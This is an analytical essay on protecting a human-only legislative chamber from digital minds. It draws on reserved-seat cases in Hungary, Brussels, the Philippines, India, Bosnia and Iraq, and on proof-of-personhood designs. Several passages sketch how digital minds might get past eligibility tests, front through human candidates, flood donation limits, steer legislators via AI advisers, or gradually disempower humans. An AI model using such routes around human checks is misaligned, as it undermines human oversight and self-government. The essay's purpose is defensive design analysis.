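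The Roma council had blocked a private school that the council's president, László Kállai, considered a step towards segregating Roma children. The mayor denied that the school was anti-Roma. In October 2002 the mayor's wife stood for the Roma council. When journalists asked about her candidacy, she replied, "I didn't write the law". Voters elected her, three other people who identified as non-Roma, and one Roma woman. The new council did not use its veto, and the school opened the following September.

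Candidates in Jászladány did not have to declare an ethnic identity, so nobody had to lie. Elsewhere, according to hvg.hu, candidates claimed a false one, and a few dozen friends could elect someone who would then have public money to distribute. The scale of the abuse is uncertain, but one official estimate found it in only 2 per cent of local minority elections in 1998.

Hungary's parliament changed the law in 2005. Since then, voters and candidates have had to belong to the minority, declare that they do, and be on its register of voters, according to the National Election Committee's *21/2006. (VII. 4.) OVB resolution on passive electoral rights* (2006). MINELRES's *Hungary* (2005) reports that the leaders of twelve of the thirteen minorities supported the reforms, with some reservations about the electoral rules. But hvg.hu said the law was worse than the problem it was meant to fix.

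The reform closed the route that the mayor's wife had used. She would now have to sign a statement that her neighbours knew to be false. But the election committee only checks that a candidate is on the register, and she is there because she applied. This confirms that she made a declaration but gives no evidence that it is true. Lawmakers have since added obstacles. For the 2024 elections, according to the National Election Office, a minority organisation had to nominate each candidate, and anyone who had been a candidate for a different minority in 2014 or 2019 could not stand.

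A stricter test would have shut out many of the people the councils exist for. Hungary's minorities ombudsman had suggested objective criteria, such as knowing the minority's language, but most Roma in Hungary speak Hungarian. A test based on past census answers would have had the same problem. *The Minority Self-Governments in Hungary* (Dobos, 2022) reports that about 315,000 people declared themselves Roma in 2011, while estimates put the true number at least twice as high.

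A register of humans might have a similar weakness. An official can confirm that it lists a certain woman born in 1971 without knowing whether the applicant is that woman. A digital mind could use the entry of someone who had died abroad or who never voted. Reporting deaths promptly would help, as would linking each entry to a living body, which is why some countries have turned to biometrics. A signed declaration would still have some use, since it makes lying an offence. But the threat of prison, which deters people because they have only one life, may do little to deter a digital mind with a backup.

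### The "false Flemings" of Brussels

A 1971 law created a new council for the Brussels area, where Dutch speakers, or Flemings, were a minority. According to the Flemish writer Joris De Deurwaerder, French speakers had gained parity in the national government, and in return the Flemings were to have half the places on the Brussels executive. A separate Dutch cultural commission would look after their interests in the city.

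Candidates stood as French speakers or Dutch speakers, but one list could contain both. The Rassemblement Bruxellois, an alliance of French-speaking parties, included several people whom De Deurwaerder described as "so-called" Dutch speakers, and he accused it of trying to take over the Dutch commission as well. Belgians came to call such candidates "false Flemings". De Deurwaerder was openly partisan, and some of these candidates may have spoken good Dutch. The alliance won 49.2 per cent of the vote, according to *Evolutie van het Franstalig bondgenootschap*, and 42 of the 83 seats.

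Belgium addressed this problem in 1989, when it set up a regional parliament for Brussels. French-speaking and Dutch-speaking candidates now stand on separate lists, and candidates must keep the language group they first declare at every later election. A later reform gave the Dutch-speaking group a fixed 17 of the 89 seats. A French speaker could still pose as a Fleming, but could then never stand on a French-speaking list. Voters may choose a list in either language, so voters from outside a language group could still control who represents it.

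In Brussels, a bilingual politician could meet the formal test for Dutch speakers while working for the other language group. A digital mind operating a cloned human body could likewise pass a medical examination. The fix used in Brussels suggests a permanent register, in which a mind once recorded as digital could never stand for election as a human, whatever body it later acquired. This would work only if officials had recorded the mind, and an owner who planned ahead would keep it off the register. The chamber would therefore still have to check whether a human brain controlled the body.

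A one-way register would also permanently bar the woman who was uploaded after forty years of voting, even if she later moved into a cloned body and began to eat, age and fall ill again. Her exclusion would be hard to justify if the chamber existed to protect biological needs.

### Nominees in the Philippines

The Philippines fills a fifth of its House of Representatives from party lists. In 2001 its Supreme Court ruled that these seats were for marginalised and underrepresented groups, and that nominees must belong to the groups they represented. The rule was hard to enforce. In 2010 Juan Miguel Arroyo, a son of the outgoing president, won a seat as the nominee of a group for security guards and tricycle drivers.

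Before the 2013 election, the Commission on Elections tried to disqualify dozens of groups. In *Atong Paglaum v. Commission on Elections* (2013), the Supreme Court sent their cases back and loosened the rules. National and regional parties no longer had to represent a marginalised group. Groups that claimed to represent one could nominate either its members or people with "a track record of advocacy" for it. The court reasoned that the constitution's framers had meant the system to help small parties generally, but the change made outsiders' candidacies easier to defend.

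Kontra Daya, a Philippine election watchdog, judged that 86 of the 156 groups on the ballot in 2025 did not represent marginalised people. Many had ties to political dynasties or large businesses. Kontra Daya is a campaigning organisation that sets its own criteria, and after 2013 some of these groups did not have to represent the marginalised. Still, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr asked Congress in December 2025 to prioritise reforming the system.

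If a human chamber adopted the advocacy rule, a digital mind that had campaigned for human hospitals for ten years could claim a seat. That might be acceptable if the chamber existed only to represent biological needs, but it would defeat the purpose of a chamber meant to keep humans among the legislators.

The party-list cases also resemble a human fronting for someone who cannot stand for election. Suppose a digital mind chooses a human candidate, pays for his campaign through a company and tells him how to vote. The candidate would correctly pass every test of who he is, whether it relied on birth records, neighbours' testimony or brain scans. The chamber could require him to publish who funded and selected him, or let only human-run organisations nominate candidates. But these would be rules about influence, and the digital mind could find another human to front for the organisation.

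### Proof of personhood

Computer scientists have worked on a related problem since at least 2002, when John Douceur described the "Sybil attack", in which one person poses as many users of a network. Methods of showing that each account belongs to a different human are called "proof of personhood".

In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", which need almost no technology. People gather in several places at the same moment, and each leaves with one token. Nobody has to give a name, because a person can be in only one place at a time. A human chamber could register voters this way, provided that no digital mind could collect extra tokens by sending many bodies to the gatherings.

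Biometric registration compares each applicant's body with those of everyone already enrolled. India's Aadhaar scheme has enrolled more than a billion people by their fingerprints and irises. Nigeria's electoral commission used a similar comparison before the 2023 election and rejected about 2.8 million of 12.3 million new registrations, many of them duplicates. These systems are good at detecting people who enroll twice, but they do not establish who is entitled to vote, and Aadhaar is not proof of citizenship.

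World, a private project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb. If the iris pattern is new, the person receives a digital credential. The project had verified more than ten million people by mid-2025. In March 2024, Spain's regulator ordered it to stop collecting data, and in May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data.

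The most detailed general design is the personhood-credentials proposal that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues published in August 2024. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The credential is stored on her phone, which can prove cryptographically to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each site sees a different pseudonym for her, which stays the same every time she uses that site. She therefore cannot open two accounts on a site with one credential, and two sites cannot use the pseudonyms to link her accounts.

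The design depends on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. A digital mind with a biological body would undermine the first assumption. Adler and colleagues also favour having several issuers, so that no single one gains too much power, and accept that someone might collect a credential from more than one of them. A few extra accounts are tolerable on a website, but in an election each extra credential is an extra vote, so a human chamber would need one issuer, or issuers that checked one another's lists.

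As of 2026, many countries routinely use biometric electoral rolls. European Union members are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of the year, which should let people prove single facts, such as their age, without revealing other personal information. Personhood credentials are mostly still a design, though some early systems resemble them. No country appears to use personhood credentials to decide who may vote.

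Even a perfect credential would prove only that a unique human enrolled, not that the same person is using it. In 2024, police in Singapore investigated people suspected of buying and selling accounts on Worldcoin, now called World. An electoral office could make it harder for a buyer to vote in the enrolled person's place by scanning her face again on polling day or requiring her to come to a polling station. She might still vote as a program had told her to, and an iris scan would not reveal that.

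### The arithmetic of errors

Every test makes two kinds of mistake. False acceptance means admitting someone the rule excludes, and false rejection means excluding someone the rule admits. Suppose H humans and N ineligible applicants try to join the roll. If the false-acceptance rate is f and the false-rejection rate is r, the ineligible share of the roll is

share = fN / (fN + (1 − r)H).

The table assumes that all 100 million humans in a country apply, that a billion digital minds also apply, and that no human is rejected.

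| False-acceptance rate | Ineligible applicants admitted | Share of the roll |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 100,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 million | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 million | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 100 million | 50 per cent |

Suppose 100 million humans and 1 billion digital people apply to vote. If the eligibility test is right 99 times in 100, about 9 per cent of the roll will be digital voters the chamber was meant to keep out. Even a smaller share could decide an election. If the humans split 52 to 48, the margin is 4 million votes, and digital voters could overturn it if they all backed the losing side and the test wrongly accepted more than 0.4 per cent of digital applicants.

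In a population of 100 million humans, a false-rejection rate of 1 per cent would exclude a million people. That number cannot grow much because the human population is limited, but the number of false acceptances grows as more copies apply. With 100 billion digital applicants, a test would have to wrongly accept no more than about one in 100,000 of them to keep them to 1 per cent of the roll.

Repeated attempts make a test easier to cheat. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an applicant who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting in. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and copies of one mind would probably pass or fail together. A test that admitted 1 per cent of applicants in a trial might admit none of a billion copies, or all of them if one had found a working trick and told the others.

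An appeals process could help the million rejected humans, but rejected digital minds could use it too. At a false-acceptance rate of 1 per cent, the test would reject 990 million digital minds. If every rejected applicant appealed, only about one appeal in a thousand would come from a human. If the appeals office wrongly allowed 1 per cent of the digital minds' appeals, it would add 9.9 million ineligible voters to the 10 million the test had already accepted.

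Limiting the number of applicants may be easier than perfecting the test. If a country set up its human roll before any digital mind could vote, it could start with its existing electorate, which would be almost entirely human. After that, most people would join at eighteen using a hospital birth record, and everyone else would apply in person at an office. If the offices could see only 3 million people a year, and 2 million of the appointments went to digital minds in borrowed bodies, a test that wrongly passed 1 per cent of them would admit 20,000. But digital minds could also book up the appointments and keep humans waiting for years.

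### Wrongful exclusion and privacy

Stricter tests have excluded eligible people in the past. From 2013, Kansas required new voters to provide documents proving US citizenship. The rule blocked about 31,000 applicants, roughly one in eight, and the great majority were eligible. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2020, noting evidence that at most 39 noncitizens had got onto the state's voter rolls in nineteen years.

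The comparison with Kansas is imperfect, because human seats might attract a billion ineligible applicants who can copy themselves, a problem Kansas never faced. A test as strict as Kansas's would be excessive when hardly anyone ineligible applies, but might be necessary later. A sensible law would let officials tighten the checks when audits found impostors. It would also require them to loosen the checks if the impostors stopped coming, because governments are usually better at tightening checks than at loosening them.

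Errors in eligibility tests also affect some groups more than others. When the Indian state of Assam published a list of its citizens in 2019, it left out 1.9 million of about 33 million applicants, including some people whose relatives were listed. Some of the 1.9 million may not have been citizens, but a document test is hardest on people who are poor, have moved often, or were born at home. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had no birth registration. Biometric tests can also wrongly reject people, since years of manual work can wear fingerprints down. If tests excluded a million humans, most of them poor, the human chamber's members would be slightly richer on average, and the chamber would have a weaker claim to represent humanity.

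Better machines can reduce some of these errors. India's identification authority reported in 2012 that its system had wrongly flagged only 0.057 per cent of new applicants as duplicates. At that rate, the system would still wrongly flag 57,000 people out of 100 million, and the figure covers only one kind of mistake. Somebody with the power to overrule the machine has to see those people in person.

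Stricter tests can also threaten privacy. A voter can replace a stolen password but not her irises, and a central database of every human's biometric data would attract thieves and governments. Unlinkable credentials avoid much of this risk, but they also make fraud harder to investigate. An auditor who suspected that 10,000 voters were one digital mind would want to see who had issued their credentials and when, but the cryptography hides that information. The chamber could let a court unmask a small random sample of credentials each year. A few innocent people would lose some privacy, and officials would learn roughly how many impostors they had admitted.

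For ordinary voters, it seems better to put the burden of proof on the state. Someone already on the roll should stay there unless officials can show that she does not belong, and nobody should lose a vote because a machine failed to read her fingerprint. This policy would let in some impostors, but that would probably do less harm than turning away large numbers of humans, as long as in-person registration kept the number of applicants down.

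### Checking candidates more closely

Investigating candidates would cost far less than investigating voters, mainly because there are so few candidates. If 500 human seats attracted six candidates each, there would be 3,000 candidates to investigate. At $10,000 each, that would cost $30 million. Investigating 100 million voters at the same rate would cost $1 trillion.

A voter can reasonably refuse to let the police interview her relatives, but a candidate has less reason to object because she has chosen public life and wants to make laws for the whole country. Journalists may interview her relatives anyway. The state could ask a candidate for original birth records, witnesses who knew her as a child, and a medical examination to confirm that a human brain controls her body. The doctor would need to report only whether she passed, so her other medical details could stay out of the file.

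A mistake about a candidate's eligibility matters more than one about a voter's, because a single impostor in a 500-member chamber could decide a close vote, while one among 100 million voters changes almost nothing. Wrongly barring an eligible candidate also takes a choice away from everyone in her district.

Whoever runs the checks could use them against opponents. The complaints against Rana came partly from political rivals, and a government that appointed the investigators could have them keep disputing opposition candidates' birth certificates. The panel should therefore include members chosen by different parties, and it should have a deadline. If it had not proved its case by the close of nominations, the candidate would stay on the ballot. This would prevent a government from keeping a rival out by prolonging an investigation, although an impostor might then sit for a whole term.

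## How outsiders can control seats that only humans may hold

A legislator in a human-only seat can serve the interests of digital minds even if she has a genuine birth certificate, no implant and no AI adviser. Outsiders can bring this about without fraud if they have power over how she wins the seat or what happens when she uses it.

### Ninety digital voters and ten humans

Suppose a district has 90 voters who are digital minds and ten who are human, and all of them may vote for its human seat. Both candidates are human. The first wants to protect the local hospital's budget, and the second would rather spend the money on cheap power for data centres.

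| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 8 | 2 |
| Digital votes | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 |

The second candidate wins easily, although eight of the ten humans voted against her. At the next election, she could keep the seat with only 51 of the 90 digital votes, even if all ten humans voted for her opponent.

This happens because the district has a joint electorate, in which every voter votes on the reserved seat. In a separate electorate, only humans would vote on it, and the first candidate would win by eight votes to two. India, Bosnia and Iraq have used joint electorates for seats reserved for a caste, nationality or religion, and in each country members of the protected group have complained that outsiders chose their representatives.

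### The Poona Pact

In August 1932 the British government offered separate electorates to India's "Depressed Classes", the castes that other Hindus treated as untouchable. Their best-known leader, B. R. Ambedkar, had asked for this. Mohandas Gandhi, who was in prison, thought separate electorates would divide Hindus permanently. He began a fast to the death, and Ambedkar gave way within days.

Under the resulting agreement, the Poona Pact, the Depressed Classes got 148 seats in the provincial legislatures, about twice as many as the British had offered, but with joint electorates. Voters from the Depressed Classes would first hold a primary in which each had a single vote, and the four most popular candidates would go on to an election open to all voters.

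A primary like this would not have saved the hospital in the example. The second candidate has two human supporters. To keep her off a panel of four, the other eight humans would have to give four rivals at least three votes each, which takes twelve votes, but they have only eight. Once she is on the panel, the digital voters can elect her. A panel of two could keep her out if the eight coordinated, for example by giving two rivals four votes each.

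Ambedkar came to see the Pact as a disaster. In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), he argued that a joint electorate let caste Hindus pick an untouchable who would act as their tool. He compared the reserved seats to "rotten boroughs", the old British constituencies whose patrons chose the MP. By his count, the Congress party won 78 of the 151 reserved seats in 1937. But Ambedkar led a rival party, and some untouchable voters surely preferred Congress. Independent India dropped the primary and kept the joint electorates.

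### The Croat seat in Bosnia's presidency

Bosnia's three-member presidency excludes Roma, Jews and anyone else outside the three main peoples, and it reserves one seat for a Croat. Voters in the Federation, one half of the country, elect both the Croat and the Bosniak member. According to *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union*, the two lists share a ballot and each voter has one vote. Bosniaks far outnumber Croats there, so they can decide the Croat race if enough of them vote in it.

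Željko Komšić, a Croat who opposes the nationalist parties, won the seat in 2006, 2010, 2018 and 2022, mainly with Bosniak votes, according to 24sata's *Čović proglasio pobjedu Darijane Filipović i zahvalio Bošnjacima što nisu presudili*. In 2022 he received 227,540 votes, against just over 180,000 for the candidate of the main Croat party, HDZ BiH. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Elections in Bosnia and Herzegovina* reports that he won hardly any votes in areas where many Croats live. Because the ballot is secret, nobody knows exactly how Croats voted, and some Croats who dislike nationalism may well have voted for him.

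Komšić did not stand in October 2026, and HDZ BiH took the seat back. Federalna's *Darijana Filipović bit će jedina nova članica Predsjedništva BiH* (2026) reported 108,952 votes for Darijana Filipović of HDZ BiH and 71,429 for Slaven Kovačević of Komšić's party, with 96 per cent of polling stations counted. According to the report, Bosniaks did not support Kovačević as they had supported Komšić. HDZ BiH's leader, Dragan Čović, thanked them for staying out of the contest and said the electoral law still had to change. The rules had stayed the same, so his party owed the seat partly to Bosniak voters' restraint.

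The single vote gives Bosniaks a reason to stay out of the Croat race, since anyone who votes in it has no say in the Bosniak one. The same rule would restrain digital voters much less. If the district of 100 also had a seat for digital minds on the same ballot, eleven digital voters could outvote all ten humans for the human seat, and the other 79 could fill the digital seat.

### Iraq's Christian seats

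Iraq reserves five of its 329 parliamentary seats for Christians, and any Iraqi may vote to fill them. The Babylon Movement, the political wing of a militia with ties to Iran, has done especially well under this rule. Its leader, Rayan al-Kildani, is a Christian under US sanctions. The movement won no seats in 2014, two in 2018 and four in 2021, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq's 2025 Elections* (2025). After the 2018 election, an official from a rival Christian party told Rudaw that Shiites had cast 30,000 of Babylon's 33,000 votes. That is an opponent's estimate, but Babylon had won only about 4,000 votes at the previous election.

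Babylon fell to two seats in November 2025, but the complaints continued. KirkukNow's *Nine Quota Seats of Minorities Secured with 121,000 Votes* (2025) reports that the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP), one of the two main Kurdish parties, had indirectly supported the other three winners. In Duhok the KDP's choice won 22,838 votes, against 22,067 for Babylon's candidate, who had the support of the other main Kurdish party. Christians in Duhok were therefore choosing between two candidates with powerful outside backers, and their votes may not have decided the result.

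The totals suggest that outsiders cast a large share of the votes. Christian candidates received 154,227 votes, and KirkukNow puts Iraq's Christian population at about 250,000, including children. About 21.4 million of Iraq's roughly 46 million people were eligible to vote. If Christians were eligible at the same rate, there were about 116,000 Christian voters. Even if all of them voted for Christian candidates, about a quarter of the votes must have come from other people. Shafaq News' *IHEC publishes final results of Iraq’s 2025 parliamentary elections* (2025) gives national turnout as 56 per cent. If Christians turned out at that rate, outsiders cast more than half of the votes. The population figure is an estimate, but it would have to be far too low to change the conclusion.

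Chaldean News' *Parliamentary Elections 2025* (2025) describes the result as a shift of influence over the seats from Babylon to the KDP. This description may be unfair to the new members, since some Christians live in Kurdish-run areas and vote for Kurdish parties anyway. Control of the seats can also lead to other offices. Shafaq News' *Christians demand election-based representation in Iraq’s new cabinet* reports that one of the three KDP-backed members later demanded that Christian representation in the cabinet reflect the parties' seats in parliament. Fautré's *IRAQ* (2025) describes Christian leaders' calls to let only Christians vote for the seats.

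### The price of a separate electorate

Limiting the vote to humans would solve the problem in the example, but Gandhi's worry about division applies here too. A candidate who needs only human votes could win by promising to make digital minds' lives worse. The political scientist Donald Horowitz argues that politicians in divided societies moderate their views when they need votes from other groups, and a separate electorate removes that need. Under Fiji's 1997 constitution, voters on ethnic rolls filled 46 of 71 seats. A military-backed government abolished the rolls in 2013, after four coups in a country where politics had long followed ethnic lines. The rolls gave politicians little reason to seek support outside their own communities, though they did not necessarily cause the coups.

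Humans could also end up isolated, with a few members of their own and no influence over anyone else. The British plan of 1932 would have addressed this by letting the Depressed Classes vote in the general constituencies as well. Ambedkar valued that second vote highly because caste Hindu candidates would have had to ask for it. Ten humans among 100 voters would gain much less from a second vote, and digital minds could fairly ask why humans should have two.

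A separate electorate also needs a register of who is human, which would involve errors, intrusions and appeals. Voters may object to the categories themselves. Kovačević, the losing candidate in Bosnia, had earlier complained to the European Court of Human Rights that residence rules and ethnic limits on who could stand prevented him from voting for the candidates who best represented him. He won in 2023, but the court's Grand Chamber ruled his case inadmissible in 2025.

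In 1947 S. Nagappa, a member of India's Constituent Assembly, proposed a compromise in which everyone would vote, but the winner of a reserved seat would need at least 35 per cent of the votes cast by the protected group. The assembly did not adopt it. Under that rule, the second candidate in the example would fail with 20 per cent of the human vote, and the first would take the seat with 38 votes out of 100. At most two candidates can pass a 35 per cent threshold. If two did, digital voters could choose between them, which would give candidates some reason to appeal to both groups. Officials would still need the register to count the human votes separately.

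### Nominations, money and staff

Outsiders can control a seat that only humans vote for by choosing who may stand. Since 2021, candidates for Hong Kong's Legislative Council have needed nominations from a committee dominated by Beijing's supporters and approval from a vetting body. Citizens still cast secret ballots for the directly elected seats, but turnout fell from 58 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in 2021. If a mostly digital party picked every candidate for a human seat, human voters might also see little point in voting. Opening the ballot to anyone with enough signatures from human voters would help, although a rich outsider could pay people to collect them.

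Candidates also need money, and donation limits are designed for donors who are separate people. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an American may give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election. If each copy of an upload had the same limit, 10,000 copies could legally give one candidate $35 million per election. Bostrom and Shulman expect that campaign finance laws may need revision because these laws rely on large groups finding it hard to coordinate. A legislature could ban digital donors, as the United States bans foreign ones, but the digital donors' owners could still give through companies or human friends.

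Donations seem to buy attention, even if they don't necessarily buy votes. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend if the office had learned that the visitors were donors. A human member who mostly met digital donors could therefore hear very little from humans, even if she voted honestly on what she heard.

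Staff can influence a member without spending money. The eligibility rule covers only the member, but a dozen digital aides might write her questions, read her letters and decide who gets an appointment. Inexperienced members probably depend on staff most. A 2002 survey of American state legislators by John Carey and colleagues found that term limits, which force out experienced members, had strengthened governors and perhaps staff. A human-only chamber could require human aides, but its members might then be slower and less well informed than those in the other house.

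### Persuading human voters

A separate electorate would prevent digital minds from voting for human seats, but they could still talk to those voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive current AI systems are, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first of four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that tried to change their minds, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

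The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Later, professional fundraisers competed with AI to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus they could otherwise keep. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only matched debaters who had trained against it. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, so a speed limit on political chatbots might protect voters more than coaching human campaigners would. Bostrom and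 Shulman suggest giving people "guardian AIs" to shield them from very persuasive systems, but somebody would then have to decide who controlled the guardians.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. So a conversation in the last week of a campaign would probably matter more than one a year earlier. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing policies, not voters choosing between candidates. Software could easily supply the 23 million hours needed to talk to 100 million voters for 14 minutes each, but getting voters to talk for that long would be much harder.

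Voters who change their minds after hearing an argument have still decided for themselves, and stopping digital minds from arguing would deprive humans of information. The objection to AI persuasion is stronger when a few companies supply all the AI systems that do the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that those companies could influence the outcome by choosing which positions their systems will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to the systems.

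### A veto that costs too much

Economic dependence can weaken a chamber even if its members and voters resist all outside influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could steadily erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover or a single breakthrough. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight wars. As AI does more of that work, governments have less need to keep people content.

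Suppose firms run by digital minds pay 90 per cent of a country's taxes, and the human chamber is considering whether to veto a bill that gives the firms first claim on electricity. The firms may not have to threaten anyone, because members may let the bill through if they expect a veto to drive the firms' servers abroad and leave hospitals without money. Charles Lindblom similarly argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that ordinary businesses respond to laws they dislike by investing less and cutting jobs, so politicians avoid such laws even when nobody lobbies them.

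It is uncertain how far this would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios share the assumption that technological progress will continue without interruption while humans lose influence. People who were losing their jobs might vote to interrupt it. States funded by oil revenue face a comparable problem, since they can cover their spending without much help from most of their citizens, and many are dictatorships. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

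Norway also put much of its oil money into a public fund. If humans bought shares in digital firms while they still had bargaining power, they could live partly on the dividends, and a veto might look less expensive. The shares would have value only while courts enforced human property rights, which the human chamber would have to defend.

### Who can change the definition

The surest way to control human-only seats is to change the legal definition of a human. If an ordinary law can change it, a digital majority could pass a one-line amendment that counts every upload as human. Similarly, a simple majority in New Zealand's Parliament could abolish the Māori seats, because the section of electoral law that creates them is not among the few parts that need a 75 per cent vote in Parliament or a referendum to change.

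In 2020, India abolished two of the reserved seats in its lower house, which the president could fill by nominating Anglo-Indians, people of mixed British and Indian descent. The government defended the change by citing a census count of 296 Anglo-Indians in the whole country. Community leaders said this was far too low, but Anglo-Indians had no veto over the count or the change.

A human chamber would need a veto over changes to its size, its powers and the amendment procedure, as well as over any new definition of who counts as human, because outsiders could otherwise use those changes to get around its veto on the definition. In 1911 the British government persuaded the House of Lords to give up most of its veto by threatening to create hundreds of new peers who would vote for the change. In 1949 the Commons used the 1911 law to shorten the Lords' remaining power of delay without their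 consent.

Members with that much protection might abuse it, for example by narrowing the definition to exclude augmented rivals, and nobody outside the chamber could stop them. One answer would be to let either house block any change to the definition, and to guarantee that a new definition never removes someone already on the register.

Outsiders can also make the rules when the groups cannot agree. Bosnia has an international High Representative who can impose laws and dismiss officials. On election night in October 2022, High Representative Christian Schmidt imposed new election rules (European Western Balkans, *Bosnian citizens elect leaders in the Presidency, Schmidt imposed new election rules*, 2022). Bosnians had not elected him and could not vote him out, though supporters could say he broke a deadlock.

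Whoever judges individual disputes has a similar power over one seat at a time. In Iraq's provincial elections of December 2023, an independent with the churches' support won the Christian seat in Basra. The Washington Institute's *Babiliyoun Movement Hijacks All Four Christian Minority Seats*, a strongly critical account, reports that a legal case the day after the results linked him to Saddam Hussein's banned Baath Party. He was disqualified, and the seat went to Babylon's candidate, although neither the definition of a Christian nor the vote count had changed.

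Bosnia's constitution tries to keep its highest court neutral by letting the president of the European Court of Human Rights choose three of the nine judges. Those three may not come from Bosnia or a neighbouring state. No judge would be a comparable outsider in a dispute over who is human, because every judge will be human, digital, or an augmented person whose own status may be in doubt. A court could require a majority of its human judges and a majority of its digital judges before removing a member of the chamber. The court would sometimes deadlock, and the member would then keep her seat.

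### Whether nominal members matter

A member installed by outsiders may still not do what they want. The best evidence on this comes from Indian villages. Since 1993 India's constitution has reserved at least a third of both village council seats and council head posts for women. In many villages the elected head's husband attends meetings, deals with officials and makes decisions. The practice is common enough to have a name, *sarpanch pati*, or "head's husband".

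In 2025 a committee appointed by India's Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which oversees village councils, published a report on how to stop men from governing in place of women elected to those councils. The committee recommended "exemplary penalties" in proven cases, along with public swearing-in ceremonies, better training and ombudspersons to hear complaints. It also suggested using AI to give the women legal and practical advice in their own languages, so that they would not have to rely on their husbands for it.

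The women still seem to make a difference. In 2004 Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo published a study of 265 village councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. The states had chosen which councils must have a woman as head effectively at random, so differences between these councils and the others were probably due to the reservation. In both states women complained more than men about drinking water, and the reserved councils invested more in it, with about nine extra water facilities per council in West Bengal. The reserved councils also gave more attention to roads in West Bengal, where women cared relatively more about them, and less in Rajasthan, where women cared relatively less.

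This pattern would be hard to explain if every head had followed her husband. But the study compared averages, so it cannot show that women with the most controlling husbands had any influence. Results also vary by place. Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao found that women heads in southern India made decisions much like men's.

Men and women both voted for these heads, so a joint electorate does not always cancel out the effect of a reserved seat. But women are about half of a village's voters, and the evidence is less encouraging for the Scheduled Castes, who are usually a minority even in the constituencies reserved for them. Rohini Pande found in 2003 that reserved seats in state legislatures had led to more benefits aimed at disadvantaged groups. But Francesca Jensenius, who studied individual constituencies over three decades, found in 2015 that reserving a seat had made no detectable difference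 to development there or to the position of its Scheduled Castes. One reason may be that members in reserved seats had to please the same majority as other members. Ten humans among 90 digital voters would be in a weaker position than either women or the Scheduled Castes.

### From husbands to AI advisers

The Indian results give some reason for hope about a human member who relies heavily on an AI adviser. A village head may take her husband's advice on everything else but still know how far she walks for water. A human legislator also gets ill and grows old, so she might notice if her adviser kept recommending cuts to hospitals, and she would still have the legal power to refuse its advice.

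Other features of the Indian case would not apply to a human-only legislative chamber. Villagers can easily see a broken well, but a clause on page 600 of a bill may harm human patients without any member noticing. Villagers can also see a husband sitting in his wife's chair and complain, but a legislator can consult a chatbot in private. And each husband controls at most one council head, whereas a single AI system could advise a whole chamber.

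Lori Beaman and colleagues found that after West Bengal had twice reserved the same council's top post for women, women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved seats. Villagers had seen women govern and thought better of them. By contrast, a legislator who lets an AI adviser do her reading for ten years may become less able to manage without it, and her voters may come to see her as unnecessary.

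A chamber could use a lottery, like the one that made the Indian study possible, to assign members to advisers from different developers. It could then check whether members who depend on public hospitals still propose more spending on them than their colleagues do. If that difference persisted whichever adviser they had, the members would still be contributing something of their own. If their proposals followed the advisers instead, the chamber would be in a worse position than a village run by husbands, because the husbands at least depend on the village's water themselves.
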